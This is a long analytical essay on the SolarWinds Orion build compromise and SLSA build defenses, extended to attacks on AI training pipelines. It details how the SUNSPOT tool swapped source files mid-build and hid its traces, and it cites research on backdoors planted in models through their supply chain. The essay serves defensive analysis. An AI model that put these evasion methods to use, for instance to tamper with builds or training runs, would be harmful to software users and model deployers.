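# The SolarWinds build compromise as a model for attacks on AI training pipelines

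## How the SolarWinds attackers altered the Orion build

The SolarWinds attack was an espionage operation that came to light in December 2020. Intruders planted a backdoor (hidden behavior that lets an attacker in) in Orion, a network-monitoring program that the Texas company SolarWinds sells to businesses and government agencies. SolarWinds delivered the backdoor to its customers in routine updates with its valid signature. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack because the attacker reaches the victims through a supplier they trust.

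The intruders altered one file on the server that built the finished program from SolarWinds' source code. They changed it only while the build was running and restored the original afterwards, leaving the developers' stored source code unchanged.

An AI training run resembles the Orion build in outline. It takes data, code and settings and produces a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The idea that an attacker could tamper with a training run as the intruders tampered with Orion rests only on analogy so far. The Orion attack itself is publicly documented in detail, because investigators recovered the tool that altered the build and published how it worked.

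### Source code, builds and signatures

Programmers write source code as readable text, and a compiler translates it into computer instructions that are very hard for people to read. The build is the whole process that turns source code and other inputs into the file the vendor ships, called an artifact. The machines and control software that run builds make up the build platform. Developers keep source code in a repository, a shared store that records every change.

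The vendor signs the artifact before releasing it. The signing tool computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file does, and combines it with a secret key that only the vendor should hold. A customer's computer can then use a matching public key to check that the signature fits the file. If somebody alters the file after signing, the check fails. NPR's April 2021 investigation, *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, compares the signature to a factory seal. The intruders made their change before SolarWinds signed the file, so the altered version carried a valid signature.

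### From first access to disclosure

SolarWinds has published two dates for the start of the intrusion. Its post of 11 January 2021, *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, put the earliest suspicious activity in September 2019, and Krebs on Security (2021) gives the day as 4 September. Four months later, SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reported that the intruders had persistent access to the company's development environment and internal systems, including its email, for at least nine months before October 2019, which puts their entry in January 2019 or earlier. The September date therefore marks the earliest work on Orion that investigators could see, by which time the intruders had had access to the company's systems for most of a year.

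The attackers began with a harmless test. Adam Meyers, who led the forensic work for the security company CrowdStrike, told NPR that he traced the first inserted code to 12 September 2019. The code only checked whether the computer had a 32-bit or a 64-bit processor and returned a zero or a one. The attackers wanted to find out whether a change made during the build would be signed and published in the version that customers downloaded. The test code appeared in the Orion release of October 2019.

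By Meyers's account, the intruders then disappeared for five months. They returned with a tool that investigators named SUNSPOT. Its only function was to insert SUNBURST, the backdoor that customers received, into Orion. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, a technical analysis published in January 2021, treats the file's build timestamp of 20 February 2020 as its likely compilation date. SolarWinds says the injections began that day and describes the tool as an updated version, which implies that an earlier version had placed the test code.

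SolarWinds released the backdoored builds between March and June 2020. In June the intruders removed their code from the company's environment. Nobody at SolarWinds identified the code until six months later, when the security company FireEye called on 12 December 2020. The public statement followed the next day.

### What SUNSPOT did on the build server

CrowdStrike recovered SUNSPOT from a SolarWinds build server and reconstructed the sequence of steps it followed. Most of the steps are precautions, and many of them guard against a failed build, which would have led developers to investigate the server.

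A scheduled task launched SUNSPOT whenever the server started, and the malware's file name resembled that of a standard Windows component. SUNSPOT first gave itself debugging privileges, which on Windows allow one program to read the memory of others. Then it checked the running programs every second for MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft tool that runs compilations. The short interval mattered because SUNSPOT had to change the source file before the compiler read it.

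A build server may compile many things, so SUNSPOT had to check whether the compiler was building Orion. It read the command that had launched the compiler from the compiler's memory and searched it for the location of the Orion project. If the compiler was building something else, SUNSPOT did not interfere.

During an Orion build, SUNSPOT replaced a source file named InventoryManager.cs with a version containing SUNBURST, which it carried in encrypted form. Before the swap, it computed one hash to check that the file on the server was exactly the version the attackers expected, and another to check that the replacement had decrypted correctly. If either hash did not match, SUNSPOT left the original file in place. According to CrowdStrike, the attackers included these checks because a replacement written for one version of the file might not compile with a later version of Orion, and a failed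 decryption would have given the compiler unreadable code.

To write the first of those hashes into the tool, the intruders needed the exact contents of one file in a private codebase, and they had to know that the file would stay the same long enough for the hash to be useful. CrowdStrike concludes that they already understood how SolarWinds built Orion when they wrote SUNSPOT. This fits the long period of access that SolarWinds later reported and its finding that the intruders had moved files that probably contained Orion source code.

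If both hashes matched, SUNSPOT backed up the original, wrote the replacement to a temporary file, and moved that file into the original's place. The compiler then read InventoryManager.cs as it would have in any build.

The replacement code contained two more precautions. Compilers print warnings about code that is legal but looks questionable, and a careful developer would investigate a new warning in a familiar build log. The intruders therefore put their additions between instructions that turned warnings off and then on again. They also attached the backdoor to a function that Orion already used, so that it would start in the background during normal operation, and they wrapped the code that started it so that any error there would stay hidden.

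After the compiler finished, SUNSPOT restored the original InventoryManager.cs and deleted the backup. The source folder on the build server then matched what the developers expected, and only the finished program differed.

The intruders also built in a way to stop SUNSPOT safely. Killing it in the middle of a swap could have left half-altered source code behind, and the next build might have failed. SUNSPOT therefore checked for an agreed marker on the system and, if it found one, completed any swap in progress before exiting.

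SUNSPOT also recorded numbered errors, including a failure to restore the original file, in an encrypted log disguised as one from the virtualization software VMware. The numbers do not follow the order of the tool's steps, which suggests to CrowdStrike that the developers added them piece by piece while debugging. The developers also seem to have cleaned SUNBURST's source code before packing it into the tool, since it had generic variable names and no comments. Meyers had hoped to find a stray note in a language that would point to the programmers, but he found none.

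The copy of SUNSPOT that CrowdStrike analyzed replaced one file in one product, but its design allowed for several files, and Meyers told NPR that the intruders could have reconfigured it for any number of other software products. SolarWinds called its own build process common throughout the industry and warned that similar tampering might be going on elsewhere. The company had an obvious interest in presenting itself as typical, but nothing in CrowdStrike's description depends on a peculiarity of SolarWinds. SUNSPOT required a server that compiled from ordinary files on disk, where a program with enough privileges could change those files during the build.

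### How many customers received the backdoor, and how many the intruders used it against

In December 2020, SolarWinds notified roughly 33,000 Orion customers and estimated that fewer than 18,000 of them might have the affected versions, according to Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*. The company later explained that the 18,000 figure came from download records, and complained that the press had treated it as a count of victims. By May 2021, SolarWinds said the intruders had actually hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST, or at most about one in 180 of those who downloaded it.

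The gap arose because SUNBURST could do nothing for the intruders until it contacted a server they controlled. Some customers never installed the update, and others installed it on machines without internet access. Among the rest, only a small share of servers showed any exchange with the intruders. SolarWinds estimated this from a sample of DNS data, the lookups by which computers find each other's addresses on the internet. The company had an interest in a low number, but official accounts also describe a small group. CISA's *Joint Statement* (2021), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued with the FBI and other bodies on 5 January, reported about 18,000 affected customers and a "much smaller number" with follow-on activity on their systems. It counted fewer than ten US government agencies in that smaller group. In April, SolarWinds' chief executive, Sudhakar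 Ramakrishna, told NPR that he put the group at about 100 companies and about a dozen government agencies, including the Treasury, the Justice Department and the Pentagon.

The intruders chose to exploit only a small number of networks. SUNBURST lay dormant for up to two weeks after installation, then sent out short messages with a brief profile of the network it was on. The intruders used these profiles to pick their targets and became active only on those networks, with traffic that imitated Orion's own. They installed further malware on networks they wanted to search more deeply. Almost every customer who received the backdoor therefore had little or nothing to notice.

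### What investigators still do not know

How the intruders first entered SolarWinds' network remains unsettled. In May 2021 the company named three likely routes: exploiting an unreported flaw in another company's software or device, guessing passwords on a large scale, or tricking an employee with something like a phishing email. SolarWinds ruled out a known flaw that it had failed to patch.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2023), the intruders logged in to SolarWinds' VPN, its remote-access system, in January 2019 using stolen credentials and a device the company did not manage. From there they allegedly moved between the corporate network and the software development zone, used several accounts with administrator rights, and disabled antivirus software.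 The complaint also dates the test code to November 2019, a month later than SolarWinds does.

In *Setting the Record Straight on the SEC and SUNBURST*, from November 2023, SolarWinds denied that its VPN had any such vulnerability and maintained that the way in was "still unknown to this day". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The January 2019 date fits SolarWinds' own estimate that the intrusion began at least nine months before the October test, and a login with stolen credentials doesn't explain how the intruders got them. The SEC conceded, in a passage of the complaint that TechTarget quoted, that the intruders might have entered earlier and by other means.

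No court will resolve the point in this case. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, and on 20 November 2025 the parties agreed to end the rest, according to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025). The dismissal is with prejudice, meaning the SEC cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases or issues, so the dismissal does not confirm either version of the entry.

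SolarWinds also could not determine what was in the files the intruders collected and prepared to send out. Little is public about how the attackers took the last step, from the internal network to the build server. Brown has said only that they broke through a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a physical one. The US government has attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and Russia denies it. CrowdStrike named no one in its analysis.

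How the attackers first got in is unknown, but this matters less for protecting a build than it might seem, because an attacker with months to work will probably find some way into a large company's network. The record describes well what happened next, when a series of ordinary checks all passed.

### Why the existing checks passed

A reviewer who read InventoryManager.cs in the Orion repository in April 2020 would have found nothing wrong, because SolarWinds found that the intruders never modified the repository. Meyers told NPR that they deliberately swapped the file after the build began because software companies tend to audit code before that point. The copy on the build server was also clean except during the build, because SUNSPOT restored the original afterward.

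The added code compiled successfully and without warnings, so the build log did not reveal it. SolarWinds then signed the result, as Krebs on Security describes, and sent it out through its normal update process. The intruders did not need to steal the signing key or forge a signature, because the file came from the company's own build server.

Customers were the least able to detect the compromise, because the update came from SolarWinds through its official channel with a valid signature. Customers who followed the advice to install only signed updates from the vendor, and to install them promptly, would have installed the backdoor. The US government's intrusion-detection system, Einstein, recognized only known threats and did not scan software updates.

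Customers could observe only how Orion behaved, and a few noticed something wrong. In July 2020, the security company Volexity found suspicious activity on a client's machines and suspected a bad SolarWinds update, but thought it had too little evidence to report. That autumn, Palo Alto Networks, another security company, found a backdoor that seemed to come from Orion and worked on it with SolarWinds for three months without finding the cause. The SEC alleges that a US government agency told SolarWinds in June that the agency's copy of Orion was trying to contact unknown websites, and that SolarWinds investigated but could not explain it. None of them traced the problem to the build, which they had little reason to suspect because the repository was clean and the signature was valid.

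FireEye got further because the intruders had stolen from it. A member of its security team noticed that an employee seemed to have two phones registered on the network, called him, and learned that the second was not his. Over the following weeks, FireEye discovered that somebody had stolen the tools it used to test its clients' defenses, and traced the break-in to Orion. It then decompiled Orion, converting the finished program back into something like source code, and found the malicious code there.

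Nobody at SolarWinds had been comparing the artifact with the source code. Brown later told a security conference that the "source code control system was not changed but the end result was changed", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Lesson Learned*. After the attack, his team first decompiled each of the company's roughly 50 products and checked the result against its source, then redesigned the build system.

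The intruders made their change during the build, between the review of the source code and the signing of the artifact. Both checks worked as designed, but neither covered the build. A valid signature proves who released a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it came from the source code the reviewers read.

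## Build defenses adopted after SolarWinds, tested against the attack

After the attack, software companies and standards bodies promoted several ways to connect a finished artifact with the source code reviewers had read. Some protect the machine that runs the build, and others produce evidence that someone can check afterward.

The main reference for the terms is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation that grades how well a build resists tampering. SolarWinds is its example of an attack on the build process. The current version is 1.2, but an early draft, *Requirements*, has the plainest definitions of some properties that later versions merged or postponed.

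### What each property means

An ephemeral build environment is a machine that the platform creates for one build and destroys afterward. It is usually a virtual machine or a container, which is a lighter, isolated workspace on a shared computer. Malware that one build leaves on its machine cannot affect the next build, which starts on a new one.

An isolated build is one that other builds and users of the platform cannot influence. Running each build on a new machine does not guarantee this, because builds may still share a cache of finished pieces that saves the compiler from repeating work. If one build can put a false piece in the cache and another uses it, the second build was ephemeral but not isolated. SLSA now treats an ephemeral environment as one part of isolation. It also requires the platform to protect the cache, keep its signing key out of every build's reach, stop simultaneous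 builds from altering each other's memory, and record any remote connection that could influence the result.

A hermetic build can use only inputs declared and fixed in advance. The early SLSA draft required the build to identify every source file, tool and library by a reference that cannot change, such as a hash, and to run without network access. An isolated build may not be hermetic. If a build on a new, private machine downloads the latest version of a library, no other build has interfered with it, but the result depends on what the library's publisher has most recently uploaded. A build can also be hermetic without being ephemeral, for instance on a server that has been reused for years but gives the compiler only the declared files.

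Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the artifact bit for bit. People usually check this by comparing hashes. A hermetic build can fail this test if the compiler writes the time into the finished file, because two runs with identical inputs will then differ. The project lists other causes, including time zones, folder names, random values and the order in which the build reads its files. A build that downloads the same fixed version of a library every time is reproducible but not hermetic, and it stays reproducible only as long as the website keeps supplying the same file.

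In an independent rebuild, someone repeats the build on a separately controlled platform and compares the outputs. SLSA calls the result "verified reproducible". A vendor that gets identical output every time but compiles only on one server has a reproducible build but no independent rebuild.

Provenance is a record of what produced an artifact, how, and from which inputs. It typically contains the artifact's hash, the identity of the build platform, and the source code's repository and revision. When the platform signs this record, it becomes an attestation, which others can verify. A vendor's ordinary signature on a product shows only who released the file. A platform can sign provenance even for a poorly protected build, such as one on an old shared server where any job could have tampered with any other.

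### The SLSA build levels

SLSA combines some of these properties into three build levels. At L1, the producer follows a consistent build process and the platform automatically generates provenance, which may be incomplete and unsigned. This helps a company catch mistakes, such as releasing a build made from the wrong revision, but it doesn't protect against an attacker, who can easily forge an L1 record.

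L2 requires builds to run on a hosted platform instead of somebody's own workstation, and the platform must sign the provenance itself. Customers can then detect changes made to the artifact after the build. Forging the provenance now takes a deliberate attack, although according to SLSA this "may be easy to perform".

L3 is meant to stop tampering during the build, which is where the SolarWinds intruders worked. It adds the isolation requirements and keeps the signing key out of the build steps' reach. The platform's control software, which starts each build and writes the provenance record, must generate or verify almost every entry. One exception is the hash of the output, which the build steps may supply. The list of libraries and tools needs to be complete only on a best-effort basis. SLSA recommends L3 for most software releases but notes that existing platforms usually need significant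 changes to reach it.

Each level applies to a single build and not to the libraries that go into it, so a product at L3 may contain components with no provenance. A commercial product like Orion also has no public repository to compare the provenance with, so customers have to rely on the vendor's claims, or on an outside auditor if the contract requires one.

None of the three levels requires a hermetic or reproducible build. The early SLSA draft had a fourth level, "SLSA 4", which required hermetic builds, complete lists of dependencies, and reproducible builds unless the producer could justify an exception. SLSA 1.0, the first stable release, postponed this level in favor of simplicity and stability, and its release notes describe the release as "less ambitious" than the draft. Hermetic builds are hard to adopt because both the platform and every individual build have to change.

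A vendor can reach SLSA's highest current build level without anyone ever having repeated one of its builds. SLSA's *Future directions* now lists hermetic and reproducible builds among the requirements that "may or may not" form part of a future Build L4. A working draft of the full SLSA specification still lists these candidate requirements, but a working draft of *Future directions* no longer mentions Build L4.

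### SolarWinds' parallel build system

SolarWinds set itself a stricter goal than L3. In 2022 it announced its "Next-Generation Build System", and almost all public information about the system comes from the company.

The design has four parts, according to SolarWinds. Build environments are temporary and destroy themselves when their task is done. Builds are deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same output. Several duplicate systems build the product in parallel, so staff can compare the results to detect unexpected changes. The system also keeps a permanent record of every build step. SolarWinds' white paper on the redesign, *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* (2022), calls the products of this parallel process "consensus-attested builds".

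A year later, SolarWinds (2023) said there were three environments, isolated and distinct from one another. The system signs and verifies each build step, and the product then goes to a separate environment for scans and security checks before release. The company argued that short-lived machines deny intruders a "home base", which SUNSPOT had in the Orion build server.

SolarWinds described the parallel process as the first of its kind, although its central comparison is known in SLSA as verified reproducible. How well the system works in practice is harder to judge. SolarWinds itself said that the system "meets or exceeds" federal guidance, but it named no outside assessor in that announcement. ITPro's *SolarWinds details 'next generation' software development process* repeated the 2022 claims without testing them. SolarWinds also promised to release parts of the system as open-source software.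 Outsiders could inspect those parts, but they could not rebuild Orion without its private source code.

### How each defense fares against SUNSPOT

SUNSPOT's behavior is documented well enough to compare with each defense's definition. The comparison is an inference, not an experiment, because CrowdStrike ran the malware in a test environment but published only an extract from the log it produced. It also matters whether the intruders could have adapted, since they wrote SUNSPOT for the build process they found and would presumably have written something different for another process.

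| Defense | Effect on SUNSPOT | How the attack could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Hermetic build | Little, because SUNSPOT carried its own replacement file | SUNSPOT swaps the file after the platform has checked the inputs |
| Isolated build | Blocks entry through another build | The intruders reach the host with administrator rights |
| Ephemeral environment | Removes SUNSPOT after each build | The intruders infect the base image or the control software |
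| Signed provenance | None on the build itself | The platform signs a record that links clean source code to a backdoored artifact |
| Reproducible build without a rebuild elsewhere | None | The infected server gives the same backdoored output every time |
| Independent rebuild | Exposes a mismatch | The same compromise reaches every rebuilder |

Cutting off network access, the best-known feature of a hermetic build, would not have stopped SUNSPOT. It was already on the build server and carried the altered source code with it, so it had nothing to download.

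The requirement to declare every input in advance comes closer to stopping the attack, since the altered InventoryManager.cs would not have matched the hash of the declared file. But if the platform checks the files as it fetches them and then passes them to the compiler, SUNSPOT can swap the file in between. A second check after the build would also pass, because SUNSPOT had restored the original by then. A stricter platform could lock the files between the check and the compilation, but hermeticity would still depend on the host to enforce it, and SUNSPOT had given itself debugging privileges there. A program with those privileges can interfere with other programs on the same machine, including the one that enforces the lock.

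Isolation has a similar weakness. SLSA requires that a build be unable to alter the memory of another build on the same machine, but this rule doesn't cover SUNSPOT, which ran outside any build job. Isolation would have helped if the intruders had entered through another job, for example by using a developer's stolen account to submit a build that left malware behind. However, little is public about how they reached the build server.

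L3 would have offered much less protection if the intruders came in as administrators, as the SEC alleged. SLSA defines an administrator as someone whose access may allow them to tamper with builds or the control software. SLSA's *Build Environment track*, a working draft of an additional set of levels, states that the existing build levels assume "full trust into the Build Platform". An intruder with administrator rights would control that platform.

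SLSA lists SolarWinds as an example under the statement that many recent attacks "could have been prevented" by the framework. Its entry for SolarWinds claims only that higher levels would make it harder for an attacker to forge provenance and to stay on the platform, and this weaker claim fits the evidence better.

Ephemeral build machines would have hindered SUNSPOT more than hermeticity or isolation between builds, because the malware had to stay on the platform. A scheduled task restarted it whenever the server rebooted, but deleting the machine after each build would have removed both the task and the malware. The intruders would have had to break in again for every build, before the compiler read the source file, and each break-in would have given someone another chance to notice.

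The intruders could have avoided this by infecting something that outlives the individual machine. Platforms copy each new build machine from a template called the base image. If the intruders had put SUNSPOT in the base image, or in the control software that sets up the machines, every new machine would have started with the malware. Destroying the machine afterward would have helped them by erasing traces of the attack. CrowdStrike could analyze SUNSPOT because investigators found it on a server that still existed. A permanent record kept elsewhere, like the one SolarWinds describes, would preserve some evidence of the attack if it covered activity on the machine outside the build steps.

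The draft SLSA track is meant to protect the base image as well. At its lowest level, the image has its own signed provenance, which the platform verifies before use. This would expose an image that was altered on its way to the platform. Higher levels check the state of the machine as it starts up, and the highest uses trusted hardware to attest to that state. Every level still depends on the software inside the image being trustworthy, and the draft acknowledges that malware with enough privileges there might get around the protections. The image also comes from a build, and intruders who compromised that build could give an infected image valid provenance, which would repeat the SolarWinds problem one step earlier. The track is not in force, and SLSA may still change or discard it.

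Signed provenance would not have changed how Orion was compiled. If SolarWinds had attached it to Orion in the spring of 2020, the control software would have fetched the clean revision from the repository, recorded which revision it was, started the build and recorded the hash of the result. The signature would have been valid and each entry accurate, but a customer who read the entries would have wrongly concluded that the clean revision had produced the Orion update.

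SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* covers a related attack, in which someone creates a false record and gets the trusted control software to sign it. L3 hardens the platform against this. The SolarWinds intruders would not have needed to forge the record, because SUNSPOT tampered with the source file instead. If they had also taken over the control software, they could have falsified individual entries in the record.

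Provenance is more useful against other attacks. SLSA gives the example of Codecov, where an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file directly to where customers downloaded it. Checking the file's provenance would have shown that it did not come from the expected build. The backdoored Orion updates would have passed the same check because they were built by the expected process on the expected server.

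An independent rebuild compiles the software on a second platform and compares the two outputs. A clean second platform would have compiled the InventoryManager.cs from the repository, so its version of Orion would have had a different hash from the infected server's. The comparison would have revealed the tampering without any knowledge of SUNBURST. The intruders' precautions against warnings and errors would not have helped them, because any change to the finished program changes its hash.

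This comparison works only if the build is reproducible. Otherwise timestamps and similar details would make the outputs differ every time, and the staff could not treat a mismatch as evidence of tampering. Reproducibility would not have helped without a second platform, though. SUNSPOT inserted the same code each time, so repeated builds on the infected server would have produced the same backdoored file.

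A mismatch between two platforms' outputs shows that something is wrong but not which platform caused it. With three platforms, a single deviating result points to the likely source of the problem, although investigators would still have to confirm it. The check protects customers only if the vendor holds back the release during the investigation.

A larger difficulty is that the parallel builds may not be independent. SLSA warns that rebuilders who all run the same software may share a vulnerability, in which case one attack can compromise them all. This applies to SolarWinds' design because the company describes its parallel systems as duplicates. If intruders put the same version of SUNSPOT on three deterministic systems, all three would compile the same altered file and produce identical backdoored artifacts, which would pass the comparison. The design therefore gives less protection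 the more the three environments share, such as administrator accounts, base images and the software that runs the builds. Intruders with as much time inside the company as the original ones had could look for anything the environments had in common.

Rebuilders outside the company would be more independent, but a commercial vendor would have to give them its source code, which SLSA calls unacceptable in many cases. SLSA also calls running several independent systems within one company "likely prohibitively expensive". If SolarWinds' system works as the company says, at least one vendor of moderate size can afford this, though its systems may be less independent than those SLSA describes.

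Even a fully independent rebuild only shows that the artifact matches its inputs. If the intruders had altered the repository, or a library that Orion uses, every rebuilder would have compiled the backdoor and all the hashes would have matched. Rebuilding would still have made the attack harder by pushing the intruders toward the repository, which they had avoided and where reviewers were looking.

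### The US government's response

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, on improving the nation's cybersecurity, on 12 May 2021, five months after the disclosure. As SolarWinds summarizes it, the order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop guidance on securing the software supply chain, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to make agencies follow it. The central NIST document is the Secure Software Development Framework, a set of recommended practices for software producers.

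OMB carried out its part through memorandum M-22-18. It required federal agencies to obtain a self-attestation from software producers, according to *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. *Software De-Simplified*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, links the standard form for these statements to the SolarWinds attack and several smaller ones. "Attestation" has a looser meaning here than in SLSA, where a build platform attests to one particular artifact. The federal form contained a company's statement about its own practices, which the company could complete without anyone rebuilding the product.

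That requirement ended on 23 January 2026, when *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) rescinded M-22-18 and a companion memorandum. Russell Vought, the director of OMB, called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and objected that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set their own assurance policies based on risk. They may still use the attestation form and refer to the NIST framework.

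Agencies may also require a vendor to supply, on request, a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. The list helps an agency find out whether it runs a library with a known flaw. It would probably not have exposed SUNBURST, because the intruders hid their code in a part of Orion that SolarWinds had written itself, so the list would have looked the same with or without it.

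Vought's memorandum removed the government-wide duty to collect the statements, so each agency now decides how much evidence to demand from a software vendor. The memorandum does not mention Executive Order 14028, and an OMB memorandum could not revoke a presidential order.

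## In what sense a training run is a build

Software engineers designed SLSA and the other build defenses for compilers and build servers. Whether any of them can protect an AI model depends on how closely a training run resembles a build.

### How a training run works

A training run starts with weights that are random or come from an earlier model. It adjusts them in small steps until the model's outputs come close to the examples in its training data. At each step, the model makes a prediction for every example in a batch, a small portion of the data. The training code then computes the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the correct answers. For a language model, an example is a stretch of text and the correct answer is the next word or piece of a word.

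Suppose a model has a single weight, *w*, and predicts a number by multiplying its input by *w*. If *w* is 2, the input is 2 and the correct answer is 6, the model predicts 4, an error of 2. If the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 4. The training code computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* increases. The gradient is −8, so raising *w* slightly reduces the loss. The code multiplies the gradient by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from *w*. With a learning rate of 0.05, *w* rises to 2.4, the prediction rises to 4.8, and the loss falls to 1.44.

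Each step in training a large model adjusts billions of weights. The work is split among many GPUs, processors suited to this arithmetic, which each compute part of the gradient and exchange results over a network. Every step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so a change early in the run affects every later step.

The training code saves a checkpoint at intervals. If a machine fails, the run can continue from the latest checkpoint instead of starting again. A checkpoint meant for this purpose usually holds the state of the update procedure, such as running averages of recent gradients, as well as the model's weights.

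### The steps from pretraining to a released model

Developers usually release a model only after more than one training run. In pretraining, they train a model from scratch on a very large dataset. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026), few organizations can afford this, so most others start from a checkpoint that somebody else has published. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, task-specific dataset. It either changes the model's weights directly or leaves them alone and produces a small additional file, called an adapter, that works properly only with the exact checkpoint it was trained on.

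In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, something scores them, and the weight updates make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from people, an automatic test, or a reward model, which is a separate model trained to predict how people would rate an answer.

Basic quantization involves no training. A program converts the weights to lower precision, for example from 16 bits each to 4, which shrinks the file to roughly a quarter of its size.

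Each of these steps reads one or more finished files and writes a new one. Some steps use more than one model. Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and merging combines the weights of several checkpoints without further training. A released model is therefore the final output of a series of steps that different organizations may have carried out.

### How the comparison with software developed

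The comparison is older than the SolarWinds attack. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that whoever trains an image classifier can hide a backdoor in it. The paper also examined how people obtained models from the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection, with 39 models. It called this process the "model supply chain", by analogy with physical products.

Gu and colleagues found 22 models linked from the Caffe collection with no published hash. Another model's hash did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. The cause was probably harmless, since the uploader may have replaced the file and forgotten to update the hash, but users would have been just as unlikely to notice tampering. Gu and colleagues urged developers to apply the lessons of software supply-chain security to machine learning, and asked model repositories to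 require digital signatures. Two years later, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) listed attacks on the machine-learning supply chain as a separate category, again using tampering at the Caffe collection as the example.

These early proposals focused on how a model reaches its users. In October 2023, Google's security team extended the comparison to the training process itself, which it said "can be thought of as a 'build'", with training data as a dependency. It argued that signing a model would reveal a swap after publication but would not address a compromised training process, and it recommended SLSA for that. The team saw no need for special machine-learning extensions to SLSA, though it wanted more work on describing datasets and pretrained models. Its ready-made solution was to train on an existing SLSA build platform, but this was only for models that need no GPUs or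 similar chips, which excludes large language models.

In Google's April 2024 white paper, *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues cited SolarWinds as a notable supply-chain attack and traced similar risks through each step of a model's development. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that attackers had already exploited some of the weaknesses in the supply chain for open models. Their slides, *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, show two diagrams with eight matching threats. The package registry in the software diagram becomes a model hub in the model diagram, and "Compromise build process" becomes "Compromise training process". The counterpart of the SolarWinds attack would therefore be an attack on the training process.

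This agreement comes mostly from one circle. Google created the system that became SLSA, and Mihai Maruseac and Sarah Meiklejohn worked on both the 2024 and 2025 papers. But others have taken up the idea. Participants at an industry meeting in September 2025 discussed extending SLSA's concepts to models, datasets and fine-tuning, according to *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026).

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) finds that SLSA and similar tools largely overlook where data comes from and how models change over time. Cesarano and Monperrus go further, claiming that the mechanisms that protect ordinary software do not transfer to AI systems.

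### How the parts correspond

SLSA's terminology page, *Build*, defines a build as a process that transforms a set of input artifacts into a set of output artifacts. A training run fits this definition, but matching its individual parts to those of a build is difficult.

| Build term | In the Orion build | In a training run | Where the comparison strains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Orion's source code | Training code and the definition of the model's structure | The code determines little of what the model will do |
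| Dependencies | Libraries and the compiler | Datasets, an earlier checkpoint, training software | Data shapes behavior as source code does, but nobody reviews all of it |
| Parameters | The project and version to build | Learning rate, batch size, number of steps | Staff may change them during the run |
| Platform | The build server and its control software | A cluster of GPUs and the software that assigns jobs to it | Code and data can enter a job that is already running |
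| Artifact | The Orion update | A checkpoint | One run produces many, and any of them can be the input to another run |
| Registry | SolarWinds' update channel | A public model hub or a company's internal store | Files with different contents may share a model's name |

Chaudhuri and colleagues explain several of these strains by noting that AI development often lacks four practices common in software development: version control, change review, scripted builds on a hosted platform, and short, cheap build cycles.

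Version control and review both concern the data. SLSA defines a source as something that people wrote or reviewed, and it does not trace the supply chain back any further. In 2023, Google called the data a dependency. That fits how developers usually obtain it, since much of it comes from outside and has gone through other people's software. It fits the data's role less well, because the same training code can produce a medical model or a legal one, depending on the data. The white paper calls datasets "arguably more important" than the code for the model's structure.

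Training datasets are so large and change so often that people may be unable to review them carefully after every change. Software companies do not read every line of the libraries they use either, so this is partly a difference of degree. But a library normally gets a new version number when its contents change, whereas staff may clean, copy or extend a dataset without giving it one. Cesarano and Monperrus add that changing a retry rule in the software that collects the data can alter a dataset even when the original sources and the training code stay the same.

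Developers could fix the versioning problem with tools such as DVC and lakeFS, which save fixed snapshots of datasets. The review problem would remain, because a matching hash shows only that the data has not changed, not that anyone has read it.

Training often involves a series of improvised steps across several systems, with no central record of them. Such a run might be too inconsistent even for SLSA's L1. This improvisation is a habit that training doesn't require, and existing software can run a whole training workflow from a description written in advance. Specialized chips are a harder obstacle because they complicate the usual methods of isolating a build.

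A software developer who finds a mistake can correct the source and build again. Repeating a long training run is expensive, so many training libraries let staff "sideload" new data or code into a job in progress. In SLSA, by contrast, the platform uses external parameters to set up a build before it starts. SUNSPOT had to swap the file before the compiler read it. A training job that accepts new inputs for weeks gives an intruder more time and an existing route for adding their own, though this is inferred from the design, not from a recorded attack.

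Google's public position has become more cautious since 2023. In the post *Same same but also different*, Chuvakin (2025), a Google Cloud security adviser, still considers AI development similar to software development but warns against transferring risk models unchanged. The three crucial differences he names are the reliance on data, the opacity of models, and the emphasis on provenance. Provenance seems to be a response to the other two rather than a separate difference, because developers who cannot learn enough by inspecting a model need a record of how it was made.

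### Crashes, reward models and quantized copies

If a machine fails halfway through a training run and the job resumes from its last checkpoint on new machines, it is more accurate to count the run as two builds, with the checkpoint as an output of the first and a dependency of the second. SLSA treats each execution of a build as independent and assigns it a single build environment, which may include many machines. If the whole run counted as one build, the checkpoint would pass through storage partway through that build without being recorded as an input.

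The checkpoint also resembles an entry in a build cache. Developers who distrust a software cache can easily delete it and recompile, but discarding a checkpoint can mean losing weeks of work.

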